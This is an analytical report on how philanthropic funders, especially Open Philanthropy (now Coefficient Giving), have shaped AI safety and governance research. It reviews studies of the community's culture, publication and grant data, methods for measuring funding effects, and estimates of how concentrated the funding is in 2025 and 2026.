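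### Money without conditions

A general-support grant pays an organisation's running costs and lets it decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was of this kind, and RAND received similar gifts that Matheny could spend as he liked.

Grants like these give researchers less need to fit proposals to the funder's priorities, because they don't have to write a separate proposal for each project. The grants can also reduce self-censorship while the money lasts. One of the nuclear analysts worked at a think tank whose main funder couldn't easily withdraw, and found some reassurance in that. The reassurance may fade as the renewal date approaches, particularly if the grant pays most of the salaries.

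General support does not prevent selection, because the funder still decides which organisations get the money. In the example of 100 researchers, 75% of the funded researchers would still study catastrophic risk even if all 40 grants came without conditions and lasted ten years. The company in Holman and Bruner's model also attached no conditions to its money.

One proposal for reducing selection is to hold a lottery among applications that pass a basic quality check. In the same example, if the funder awarded 20 of its 40 grants by lottery, with 10 going to each group, and the other 20 in its usual 3:1 ratio, the totals would be 25 and 15, and the share studying catastrophic risk would be 62.5%. In the later simulations of industrial selection, a second funder choosing at random also made it harder for the company to mislead the community. However, a lottery would have fitted awkwardly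 with Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving, which relies on the judgement of a few people.

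## What studies of the field's growth found

Several writers have examined how the AI safety community grew, usually treating governance as one part of it. They describe its beliefs, habits and donors well, but none could observe what the same people would have done with different funding.

### The habits of a community

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community. A community's epistemic culture is its members' habits for learning things and agreeing on what they know. For example, a cardiologist may wait for a large trial before believing a claim, while people in another field may trust an average of many guesses or an essay by someone they respect.

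Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four places where this culture operates: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imagined student who is drawn into the field without anyone having to tell them what to think. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on risks from AI, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

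Ahmed told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that the rise of FTX had prompted the study. She knew the community from her time at Berkeley, when it was small and close-knit, and wanted to see how a sudden influx of money would change it. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to pay for a term off from teaching. By her account, they thought of the money as "just a grant" and didn't ask about the ideas behind it. These professors gained time for the research but don't seem to have adopted the donor's outlook.

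### Where the money enters

Donors pay for much of the first channel. Open Philanthropy supported the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Campos and Schiff list forums, online courses and training programmes among the things philanthropy built for the field.

Some funders offered prizes for forecasting work. In 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. After FTX went bankrupt, he wrote that the winners would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, which awarded six entries a total of $225,000, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It accepted work published since 23 September 2022, so people who had written for the Future Fund's prizes could still enter.

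Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. It also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a forecasting tournament, because it was interested in challenges to its own worldview. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, though it recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million to the institute in December 2022.

The contest rewarded people for changing the donor's mind, but only on two questions the donor had chosen: when transformative AI would arrive, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. An entrant could argue that the danger was small, but an essay on AI being used to make unfair decisions about benefits would have answered neither question.

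Money for research papers mostly comes through calls for proposals. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months in 2025 for topics its staff had chosen with technical advisers. It welcomed applicants who had barely thought about those topics, and said many researchers had switched into safety research over the previous few years. This suggests that established researchers sometimes change direction. But the call was for technical work, and some researchers may have switched because language models had made the subject more interesting.

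### Objections to the study

One early reader from the AI safety community complained that the paper opened by listing what the researchers did without stating a main finding. The complaint is partly justified. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the community's social life and its research reinforce each other, which is plausible, but they don't say what evidence would have led them to conclude the opposite.

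Ahmed and her co-authors also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth. That community has its own conferences, friendships and donors, so without a comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed was not a neutral observer, since Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she was working, lists the AI Now Institute among her previous employers.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes the study but argues that the community is hard to dismiss as insular. Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, points out that its members come from many countries and disciplines and that some would lose money under strict rules. But he traces part of this international reach to effective altruism's local chapters, so members in different countries may still get their ideas from the same sources.

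*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that the study shows a risk of monoculture but criticizes it for proposing no minimum standards for research. This criticism does not dispute the study's description of the field. The paper proposes requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

The paper's review process raises another doubt. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. They told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work, partly because reviewers elsewhere had found many of the papers too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. Sympathetic reviewers can help unusual work get published, but they may also share an author's blind spots. Ahmed and her colleagues have a similar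 concern about AI safety.

### From the early institutes to Open Philanthropy

Campos and Schiff describe the field's history as a shift of power. At first, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the influential work. They expected alignment to be extremely difficult and thought AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point.

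In 2015 and 2016 a group from effective altruism, led by Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Christiano, gained influence. They considered the technical problem less daunting and expected progress to be more gradual. If they were right, it made sense to experiment on real systems, work closely with companies and learn how to govern AI as it developed.

Campos and Schiff say the money came with a different outlook from the one that had dominated before. They think Open Philanthropy expressed its ideology in ways that ranged from training young researchers to starting new organisations. But they say the funding also helped to sustain both of the older institutes, so the funder wasn't trying to deprive the rival view of money. They don't describe any project that failed to get a grant because of its outlook.

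These studies explain why a grantmaker's beliefs could matter so much in this field. A conservation funder can measure water quality or count species, but nobody can count the extinctions that a grant prevented, so a funder of AI safety has to rely on its own view of how AI will develop. The field also began without degree courses or established credentials, so funders had to back people who lacked the usual signs of ability. When an idea gets no early funding, its critics and supporters may never learn whether it was any good.

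Campos and Schiff drew on books, news reports, academic papers and forum posts, and they call for interviews and proper historical research. They make some small mistakes, such as dating the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute two years too early and treating the full $1 billion pledged to OpenAI as money donated.

Campos founded SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, so he belongs to the sector he describes and knows things about it that an outsider would not. His position may also explain why much of the chapter is advice on how the sector could succeed, and less of it is about whether the sector should have had so much money.

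Much of that advice comes from other social movements. The climate and animal welfare movements presented their causes early on as social problems, whereas AI safety presented its cause as a technical one, and the public can do little if the solution is advanced computer science. With few resources, the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira won changes from companies by using hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly with their employees. Radical activists can also make moderate ones look like better negotiating partners, though Campos and Schiff acknowledge that research on this effect has found harm as well as benefit.

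Campos and Schiff add that a movement with a few rich donors depends on those donors' fortunes, as the collapse of FTX showed. This is a good argument for raising money more widely, but it explains less well how AI safety became technical, because the early institutes had framed the problem as technical before the large grants began. They also think the sector may most resemble other projects led by experts, such as nuclear safety, which never had a mass membership.

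### Life outside the universities

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called the field a "near-monoculture" in a short commentary, "AI safety on whose terms?". The commentary gave their judgement and did not report a study. Campos and Schiff trace the criticism partly to the influence of the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Rationalists prize uncomfortable truths, strict standards of argument and numerical estimates. On this explanation, the field's sameness comes from a culture that already existed and that the donors shared.

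Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after Open Philanthropy changed its name, gives more practical reasons for the field's separation from universities. Until recently, most academics considered alignment a fringe subject, and federal agencies had little interest in it. University labs couldn't afford the computing power. Even the fastest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, which seemed very long to people who expected human-level AI within a few years.

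The community built its own training programmes, funders and forums. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers gave for not publishing in the usual academic venues, and none of those reasons involved a donor. The researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

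The separation has benefits. Researchers share results quickly and for free, and nonprofits avoid the controls that companies impose. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. In that case researchers censored themselves because of their employer, and a philanthropic grant would have given them more freedom.

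The harm is mostly to the quality of the work. Outsiders check less of it, and newcomers reinvent methods that other researchers already have. Friends and former colleagues are hired more easily because vetting a stranger takes time. The article also describes a small circle of donors paying for much of the training, and close personal ties between funders and grantees. Christiano, for instance, is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving.

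Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the article's most direct claim that funding influenced research topics. He blames a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He knows the field well, but he considers this research misguided, and the article doesn't test his explanation against others, such as students' own enthusiasm.

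Transformer published claims that AI governance researchers suffer from groupthink and that the field's funders are too close to them, even though its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as disclosed in the article. This is one piece of evidence against a chilling effect, though the article also says that AI may be as dangerous as the community thinks.

### Did the money or the outlook come first?

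In all these accounts, the outlook is older than the large grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's table of 323 events up to mid-2026, lists several institutes founded before 2013 but no grants from that period. The table is incomplete, because the institutes already had a few donors, but those donors gave little compared with later funders. Karnofsky and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had both taken up effective altruism before they directed money to AI safety.

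So a shared outlook attracted the first big donors. Most likely, a loop then formed in which the donors paid for courses, fellowships and forums, and these brought in people who came to share the outlook. Ahmed and her colleagues describe the second part, how newcomers joined and came to share the outlook, in most detail, while Campos and Schiff give more weight to the donor's strategy. Neither account shows how many of the newcomers would have arrived anyway after ChatGPT made the subject famous.

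The collapse of FTX, one of the community's largest donors, is a rough test of whether the community existed mainly for the money. Ahmed had wondered whether it would still exist a year later, and found that it had grown. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, so this shows only that the community could survive losing one rich donor while it kept another.

Some writers define the community partly by its funding. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, describes it as people bound together by shared commitments, shared methods and "overlapping funding networks". A study that starts from this definition will find that members share donors, but that finding isn't evidence that the donors made them think alike.

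There is also less evidence that the outlook displaced others. Metcalf, a strong critic of the community, told Hendrix he thought most work on AI was still practical and grounded, and lacked only the community's level of money, attention and coherence. Wang (2024) says in *Contesting AI Safety* that the culture Ahmed and her colleagues describe drives much of today's research and policymaking. He also notes, however, that the White House's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" to cover civil rights and job disruption as well as biological threats.

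### Missing evidence

Nobody has published a study of the applications that Open Philanthropy rejected. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety there, wrote that his team had found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund, and that a shortage of grantmakers had held the team back. So some proposals may have failed only because the staff were too busy.

Interviews with grantees alone wouldn't settle whether a funder chose researchers for their beliefs. Suppose 80 out of 100 funded researchers say they already worried about catastrophic risk before their first grant. If 80 out of 100 rejected applicants say the same, the funder probably wasn't selecting for that belief. If only 40 do, the funder was probably selecting for the belief or for something correlated with it. The interviews would also have to include people who never applied because they assumed they would be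 rejected.

Ahmed told Hendrix that her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Advice like this would make it harder to know which students and officials had come through the community's programmes.

People who left the field might be the most useful to interview. They could say whether they had lost a grant, changed their minds, quarrelled with colleagues or taken a better-paid job at an AI company, and whether anyone had discouraged a project they still wanted to do. Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues began a second study, on how alignment researchers do their daily work. It could show how people in the field choose problems, but researchers would have to look elsewhere for those who had left.

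## What grant and publication data can show

Grant and publication records could show how many researchers changed subject after being funded, and interviews could explain why they chose their subjects. No study seems to have used such records to measure Open Philanthropy's effect on AI governance research directly, though an obscure one may exist. The closest studies count either papers or grants, and none links the two for this funder.

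### Counting papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted these into eight categories, such as alignment, ethics and bias, and policy and governance. They divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper.

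The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only about 4% of their papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with risks such as misinformation and persuasion or high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 compared with 8).

These figures support the complaint that researchers neglect harms from products already in use, but the neglect is worst at the companies. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, which they say spread to universities through centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave that centre millions of dollars, so its money could be part of the explanation. But the study has no data on who paid for each paper, and it doesn't compare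 the Berkeley centre's papers with those of other academics. Its definition of AI governance research also includes technical safety work, and its list of institutions omits GovAI, RAND and Georgetown's CSET.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, selected from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could be linked in five steps through co-authors, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random.

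The separation seems real, but the first number may overstate it. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of those authors as mixed, because their papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. Co-authorship data alone also can't show what caused the separation, because people trained in machine learning and people trained in law might seldom write together no matter who funded them.

The keywords also cause a problem for studying governance. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, while "existential risk" and "AI arms race" are on the safety list. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords divided by the total, so an abstract that mentions governance, regulation and existential risk scores 1/3 and counts as mixed. If the same author's next abstract mentions only governance, it scores 0 and counts as pure ethics.

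*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses a broader sample in one respect, adding preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers to the usual conference papers. A language model classified 95.4% of the 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field, though that field may not have been relevant to many of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the two communities have different funding sources but leave the study of institutions and incentives to other researchers.

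*Whose Safety?* has the best available figures on change over time, covering 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers. Their share fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences, which is the only hint that research on catastrophic risk displaced research on present harms.

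That is useful evidence about academic AI research, but only 27 of the 2,182 safety papers were about policy, governance, strategy or forecasting. The growth in safety papers also had several possible causes, including better language models and the companies' own spending.

### Counting grants

In October 2024, the LessWrong user 22tom classified the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's database. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) reports $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, of which 68%, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks (tests of what models can do). Excluding that category, technical grants were projected to fall 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024.

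Most of the evaluation grants were related to a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. They are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy could quickly change what it funded, but weaker evidence that research changed, since some grantees may have been building benchmarks already.

22tom spent a few hours on the analysis, classified most grants by name alone, and warned that there were errors. The projection for 2024 may also be too low. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that entries typically appear within a few months of a grant, so an October count would miss some grants made that summer. More importantly for governance, 22tom separated out the policy grants and analysed only the rest.

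Grants and publications can be linked by subject. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on the moral status and rights of robots with research on reducing bias in AI. The robot literature had 9,694 publications and 1,591 grants, or 0.16 grants per publication. The bias literature had 8,769 publications and 4,467 grants, or 0.51 per publication. Research on bias, a present harm, therefore had about three times as many grants. But neither subject is catastrophic risk, and the totals don't show whether any particular funder changed what people wrote.

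### How a direct study could work

A researcher with a modest budget could do much better by following the same people over time.

1. List the papers, starting several years before Open Philanthropy's AI programme. The list should include people who study discrimination and labour as well as people who study catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated list, which would be a good start, though it needs older papers and more work from think tanks.
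2. Read the acknowledgements to find out who paid. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified the funders of about 49,800 AI papers, so this is feasible on a large scale, but it warns of mistakes in matching funders' names.
3. Classify each paper by topic without looking at who funded it. A paper about testing models for both bias and dangerous capabilities should count towards both topics.
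4. Match authors to grants. If a grant supports a whole institute, count everyone who works there as funded from that date. Record other donors too, perhaps with the help of the site that *EA grants database a new website* announced, which pools grants from funders in effective altruism.
5. Compare each funded author's topics before and after the grant with those of unfunded authors who had similar training, seniority and earlier topics.

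The classification needs a careful check, because two classifiers can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. When *Whose Safety?* tested whether two language models agreed about which papers to keep, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for their two human annotators, but this appears to be the plain agreement rate, because it equals exactly 111 matching decisions out of 120.

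The comparison in the fifth step is what economists call a difference in differences:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before)

Comparing how the research topics of funded and unfunded authors changed after the grants gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants. Their earlier publications offer a partial test of this. If authors who got grants in 2020 were already moving towards catastrophic risk between 2017 and 2019, and the comparison group wasn't, the money probably followed the change instead of causing it. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant in the same call would make a better comparison group, but only the funder has the list.

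### An invented example

Suppose that 100 authors receive grants and 200 don't. Of those without grants, 100 resemble the funded authors and 100 are typical of the wider field. All the numbers here are invented.

| Authors | Share of papers on catastrophic risk, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Unfunded, similar | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| Unfunded, typical | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

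In the later papers, funded authors devoted 76% of their work to catastrophic risk, compared with 24% for typical unfunded authors. Of that 52-point gap, 50 points existed before anyone received a grant, so looking only at the later papers would exaggerate the influence of funding. The funded group's share rose by 6 points, only 2 more than the 4-point rise among similar authors.

A small result like this would count against the claim that grants changed people's minds or pushed them into new subjects. The funder could still have narrowed the field, because money can also help people write more. Suppose the funded group and the typical group each wrote 100 papers in the earlier period, leaving out the similar unfunded authors for simplicity. Catastrophic risk then accounted for 90 of the 200 papers, or 45%. Suppose also that the grants let the funded group write 200 papers in the later period,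 while the typical group still wrote 100. Catastrophic risk would account for 152 + 24 = 176 of 300 papers, or 59%. Without the grants, it would have been 74 + 24 = 98 of 200, or 49%.

So the grants raised the subject's share of the field by about ten points, although hardly any researchers changed subject. Papers on other subjects increased from 110 to 124, but their share fell from 55% to 41%. A critic could accurately cite the falling share and a defender the rising count, so a good study would report both.

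The before-and-after comparison also leaves out people who published nothing before their first grant, since they have no earlier topics to compare. This is a serious omission because the field recruited so many people through fellowships. One separate analysis would have to follow newcomers, and another would have to record who stopped publishing.

### Grants and papers that are hard to match

Coefficient Giving says its databases contain the vast majority of its grants. It withholds a few because publication could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political settings. These exceptions may be rare, but they aren't random, and political work is among the most relevant to a study of AI governance. Contracts are another gap. Open Philanthropy published a $612,185 contract with the research group Rethink Priorities for AI governance projects, but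 noted that it didn't typically publish pages for such agreements.

Grants missing from the data tend to make the effect of funding look smaller than it is. If the true effect is 10 points, and 30% of the authors counted as unfunded actually had grants, funding will have shifted the comparison group by 3 points. The study would then report an effect of 7 points.

An earlier attempt to trace company money had large gaps in its data. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) checked whether 267 computer science professors who worked on AI had ever had financial ties to large technology companies. It found that 125 had and 23 hadn't, but couldn't determine this for the other 119. The true share with ties could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

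Even a published grant may be hard to connect to a paper if its description doesn't name a project or an author. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* says only that GovAI would use its $441,613 for research and for developing a talent pipeline. By contrast, *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, also from Good Ventures, says that the $443,732 Carnegie received in April 2025 was for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. A researcher could look up what Sheehan published before and afterwards.

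General support is even harder to trace to research. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Responsible Innovation $3 million over two years, but the group also promotes issues and runs educational programmes, so an outsider can't tell how much of the money paid for policy research.

Acknowledgements often don't show how much each funder contributed. RAND's *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) thanks ten sources of gifts as a group, with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy listed separately, so a careless count could include the same money twice. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names no donors and refers readers to a list on its website. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) names Microsoft, Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures and the Sloan Foundation, but gives a grant number only for Sloan. A study could still count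 these papers as funded, but it couldn't measure how much of the work depended on Open Philanthropy.

Similar problems affect philanthropy in general. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) assembled data on 926,124 American grants worth $208 billion, but describes donors as much less transparent than the federal government. It also found that relationships between donors and recipients become more entrenched over time. If that holds in AI governance, a study would find many researchers who gained funding but few who lost it. Those few would be valuable evidence, because a researcher who returned to an earlier subject when a grant ended would be a fairly clear case of funding influencing the choice of subject.

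The papers can also be hard to find, because many AI governance researchers publish reports, policy memos and forum posts, which conference databases leave out. Think tank reports can at least be collected. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked AI policy papers from 36 organisations, including CSET, RAND and AI Now, and *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) used policy documents to study 231 think tanks. Counting forum posts takes more judgement, because one idea may appear as a comment, a post, a preprint and a finished report. Counting all four would make prolific posters look more influential than they are, but counting only the report would miss ideas that researchers dropped before writing one.

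There may be few early papers to compare with. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research activity had grown significantly since 2015 but that there was a "severe lack" of work on concrete policies for AI. If few people wrote about governance before the grants began, newcomers will have written much of the published work.

### The arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many researchers changed their plans whether or not they had a grant. At the conferences *Whose Safety?* covers, safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. A study that followed an author from 2021 to 2024 could easily credit a grant with a change that ChatGPT caused.

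Comparing funded authors with unfunded ones can separate the effect of funding from the effect of ChatGPT only if ChatGPT affected both groups equally, and it may not have. Scholars who already worried about advanced AI suddenly had a large audience for that subject, while scholars of welfare software may have stayed with it or started to study chatbots that give bad legal advice.

Ending the analysis in November 2022 would be safer, but it would leave about two years in which to see a change, because most of the early grants devoted to governance date from 2020. Someone who takes a year to write a report might have published only one or two in that time.

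### Two natural experiments

A natural experiment here is an event that changes who gets money for reasons unrelated to their research. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 looks like a good one, since the failure of the FTX exchange had nothing to do with what the fund's grantees wrote.

The best comparison would be between early FTX grantees, who could probably keep their money, and later ones, who often had to return it or never received it. The same staff chose both groups, and both lived through ChatGPT's release, which came 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Comparing people who lost FTX money with people who never had any would be simpler but less reliable, because the fund had selected only the first group.

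This could show whether losing a grant made people leave the field or change topic. The study would be small, because the fund operated for only about nine months and many of its AI grants were for technical work. Early grantees may also have differed from later ones, perhaps because the fund's staff already knew them. Some people who lost grants may have turned to Open Philanthropy, in which case their staying in the field would be evidence of a second donor's influence, not of independence.

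In 2024, Good Ventures, the donor in question, stopped funding some sub-causes, so a group could lose support even if Open Philanthropy's staff still admired its work. But Good Ventures chose which subjects to leave. If research on one of them later declined, the loss of money might be the cause, or researchers might have lost interest for the same reasons as the donors.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. A forum post titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* reports that the Navigation Fund replaced the lost funding at one affected group, Wild Animal Initiative, through 2026. A few months after the announcement, the writer hadn't heard from many of the other affected groups. Researchers can learn little about the effects of losing funding from a group that replaced it, though such a case does show that another donor was willing to fund the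 group.

A more promising test would use the groups that kept most of their support. Habryka believed that a group could lose all of its support by doing a little unwelcome work. If these groups believed the same, those that depended heavily on Good Ventures should have dropped the excluded subjects sooner than groups that did the same work with other donors' money. Researchers could check this using staff lists, project pages and old reports, but they would first need to know exactly which subjects Good Ventures had excluded, and Muehlhauser described those boundaries as fuzzy.

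## Whether the concentration has fallen since 2023

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 left Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, without a serious rival among funders of AI safety. Other funders have appeared or grown since then, but Coefficient Giving has grown too. The number of funders alone doesn't show how much researchers depend on Coefficient Giving, because funders also differ in how much they give, what they want to fund, and where their money comes from.

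Suppose one foundation gives a field $90 million a year and nobody else gives anything. If ten donors arrive with $1 million each, the field has eleven funders but the foundation still supplies 90% of the money. If a single donor arrives with $90 million instead, the foundation's share falls to half. That should help a researcher the foundation has turned down, but it won't help much if the new donor made a fortune at the same company, listens to the same advisers and also thinks the research is unimportant.

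### More funders, but some of the same donors

Three new funders, Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and the Foresight Institute's AI Safety Fund, began making grants in 2023 and together committed only about $8 million that year. The investor JueYan Zhang started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund the same year, and it raised about $30 million from several donors in its first three years. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, started making grants in 2026.

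Small funders can still reach many people. Manifund lets individual grantmakers make their own decisions in public, often within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than the 226 AI safety grants Coefficient Giving published for the year. But Manifund's grants totaled about $6 million, compared with about $400 million for Coefficient's. Manifund's average grant was about $26,000, which might pay someone to try out an idea for a few months but wouldn't keep an institute open.

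New grantmakers don't always bring new donors, either. In 2026 Habryka, who had accused Good Ventures of blacklisting certain ideas, announced a grantmaker called Lightcone Commons with about $20 million for its first round. Its initial money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Lightcone Commons still makes funding decisions more independent because it has its own evaluators, so a researcher rejected by Coefficient's staff might get some of Moskovitz's money after all.

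The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, ran short of money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped funding it directly and offered to match other people's donations for a limited time. This made the fund more independent but contributed to the shortage. By 2026 the fund was looking for new leaders and had not published a report on its grants since early 2024.

### Coefficient Giving's share

The table gives rough figures for AI safety as a whole, based on published grants, funders' statements and some guesswork. The Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund don't publish annual totals, so for each fund the table uses the same approximate yearly rate in both years.

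| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
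| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | $3 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | – | $4 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,793 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

The largest funder's share in 2025, 72%, was between the two figures for 2022, which were 62% with FTX's grants and 86% without them. The index of concentration was about 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders, which is also between the 2022 figures of 2.1 with FTX and 1.3 without. So by 2025 the field had partly recovered from the loss of FTX, but the largest funder was still more dominant than during FTX's few months of grantmaking.

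These numbers could be quite inaccurate. Coefficient's $400 million leaves out unpublished grants, and it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks that may pay for some work on other dangers. The total for the field is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times as much as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. If the total was in the same range in 2025, Coefficient's $400 million would have been 53% to 89% of it.

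The forecast for 2026 points to a real fall in Coefficient's share, even though its own giving would more than double. Giving by other funders would rise about fivefold, from $154 million to $793 million. That increase may matter more than the share itself to applicants Coefficient has rejected, because they can still apply for that money.

But the fall depends on two doubtful estimates. The one for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and runs some funds of its own, doubles what it directed in the first half of the year, and one or two very large gifts could explain that half-year's total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the $250 million counted for AI safety is a guess. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%.

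### Whose money and whose judgement

Coefficient can also bring in new donors without giving up much influence, because it advises them. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than her and Moskovitz. Perhaps little of that money went to AI, since earlier outside donors had followed Open Philanthropy's advice mostly on global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

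If $50 million of Coefficient's $400 million for AI safety came from other donors, Good Ventures would have supplied 63% of the field's money in 2025, which is the relevant figure for a group worried about depending on one couple. Coefficient's staff would still have had a say over 72%, which matters more to a researcher whose ideas they dislike.

When Open Philanthropy appealed for more donors in October 2025, it hoped they would "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It occasionally offered to match their gifts dollar for dollar so that grantees would diversify. It claimed that the projects it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This estimate was part of a pitch to donors, so it may be too high. If it is even roughly right, concentration would have done considerable harm by leaving some of the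 best projects underfunded when the main donor didn't want to fund them or wasn't a suitable source.

New donors who follow these recommendations would pay for work that Good Ventures won't support, but they are less likely to correct a blind spot that Coefficient's staff share. The appeal also pointed donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both advise people independently and could offer a second opinion.

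### How much of the new money is for governance

Much of the growth is in technical research. In July 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Observer calls it Coefficient's largest grant for technical AI safety so far. It could exceed the combined 2025 giving of all the other funders in the table, although Resolution may spend it over several years. Redwood's $36 million grant in November 2025 was about as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total giving that year.

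Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new organisations. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, which had launched by September 2026, cites "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This could bring in people with no previous connection to the funder. But they will be starting organisations in response to Coefficient's priorities, which still centre on "transformative AI", the term Karnofsky defined in 2016.

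Among the other funders, Tallinn has shown the clearest interest in governance. His priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and ways to switch systems off. Several of these would restrict AI companies much more than the licensing that critics attacked in 2023. The Tactical Opportunities Fund helped fill a gap in technical research. Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic science, and Macroscopic Ventures is interested in misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It is unclear how much of Longview's money goes to governance.

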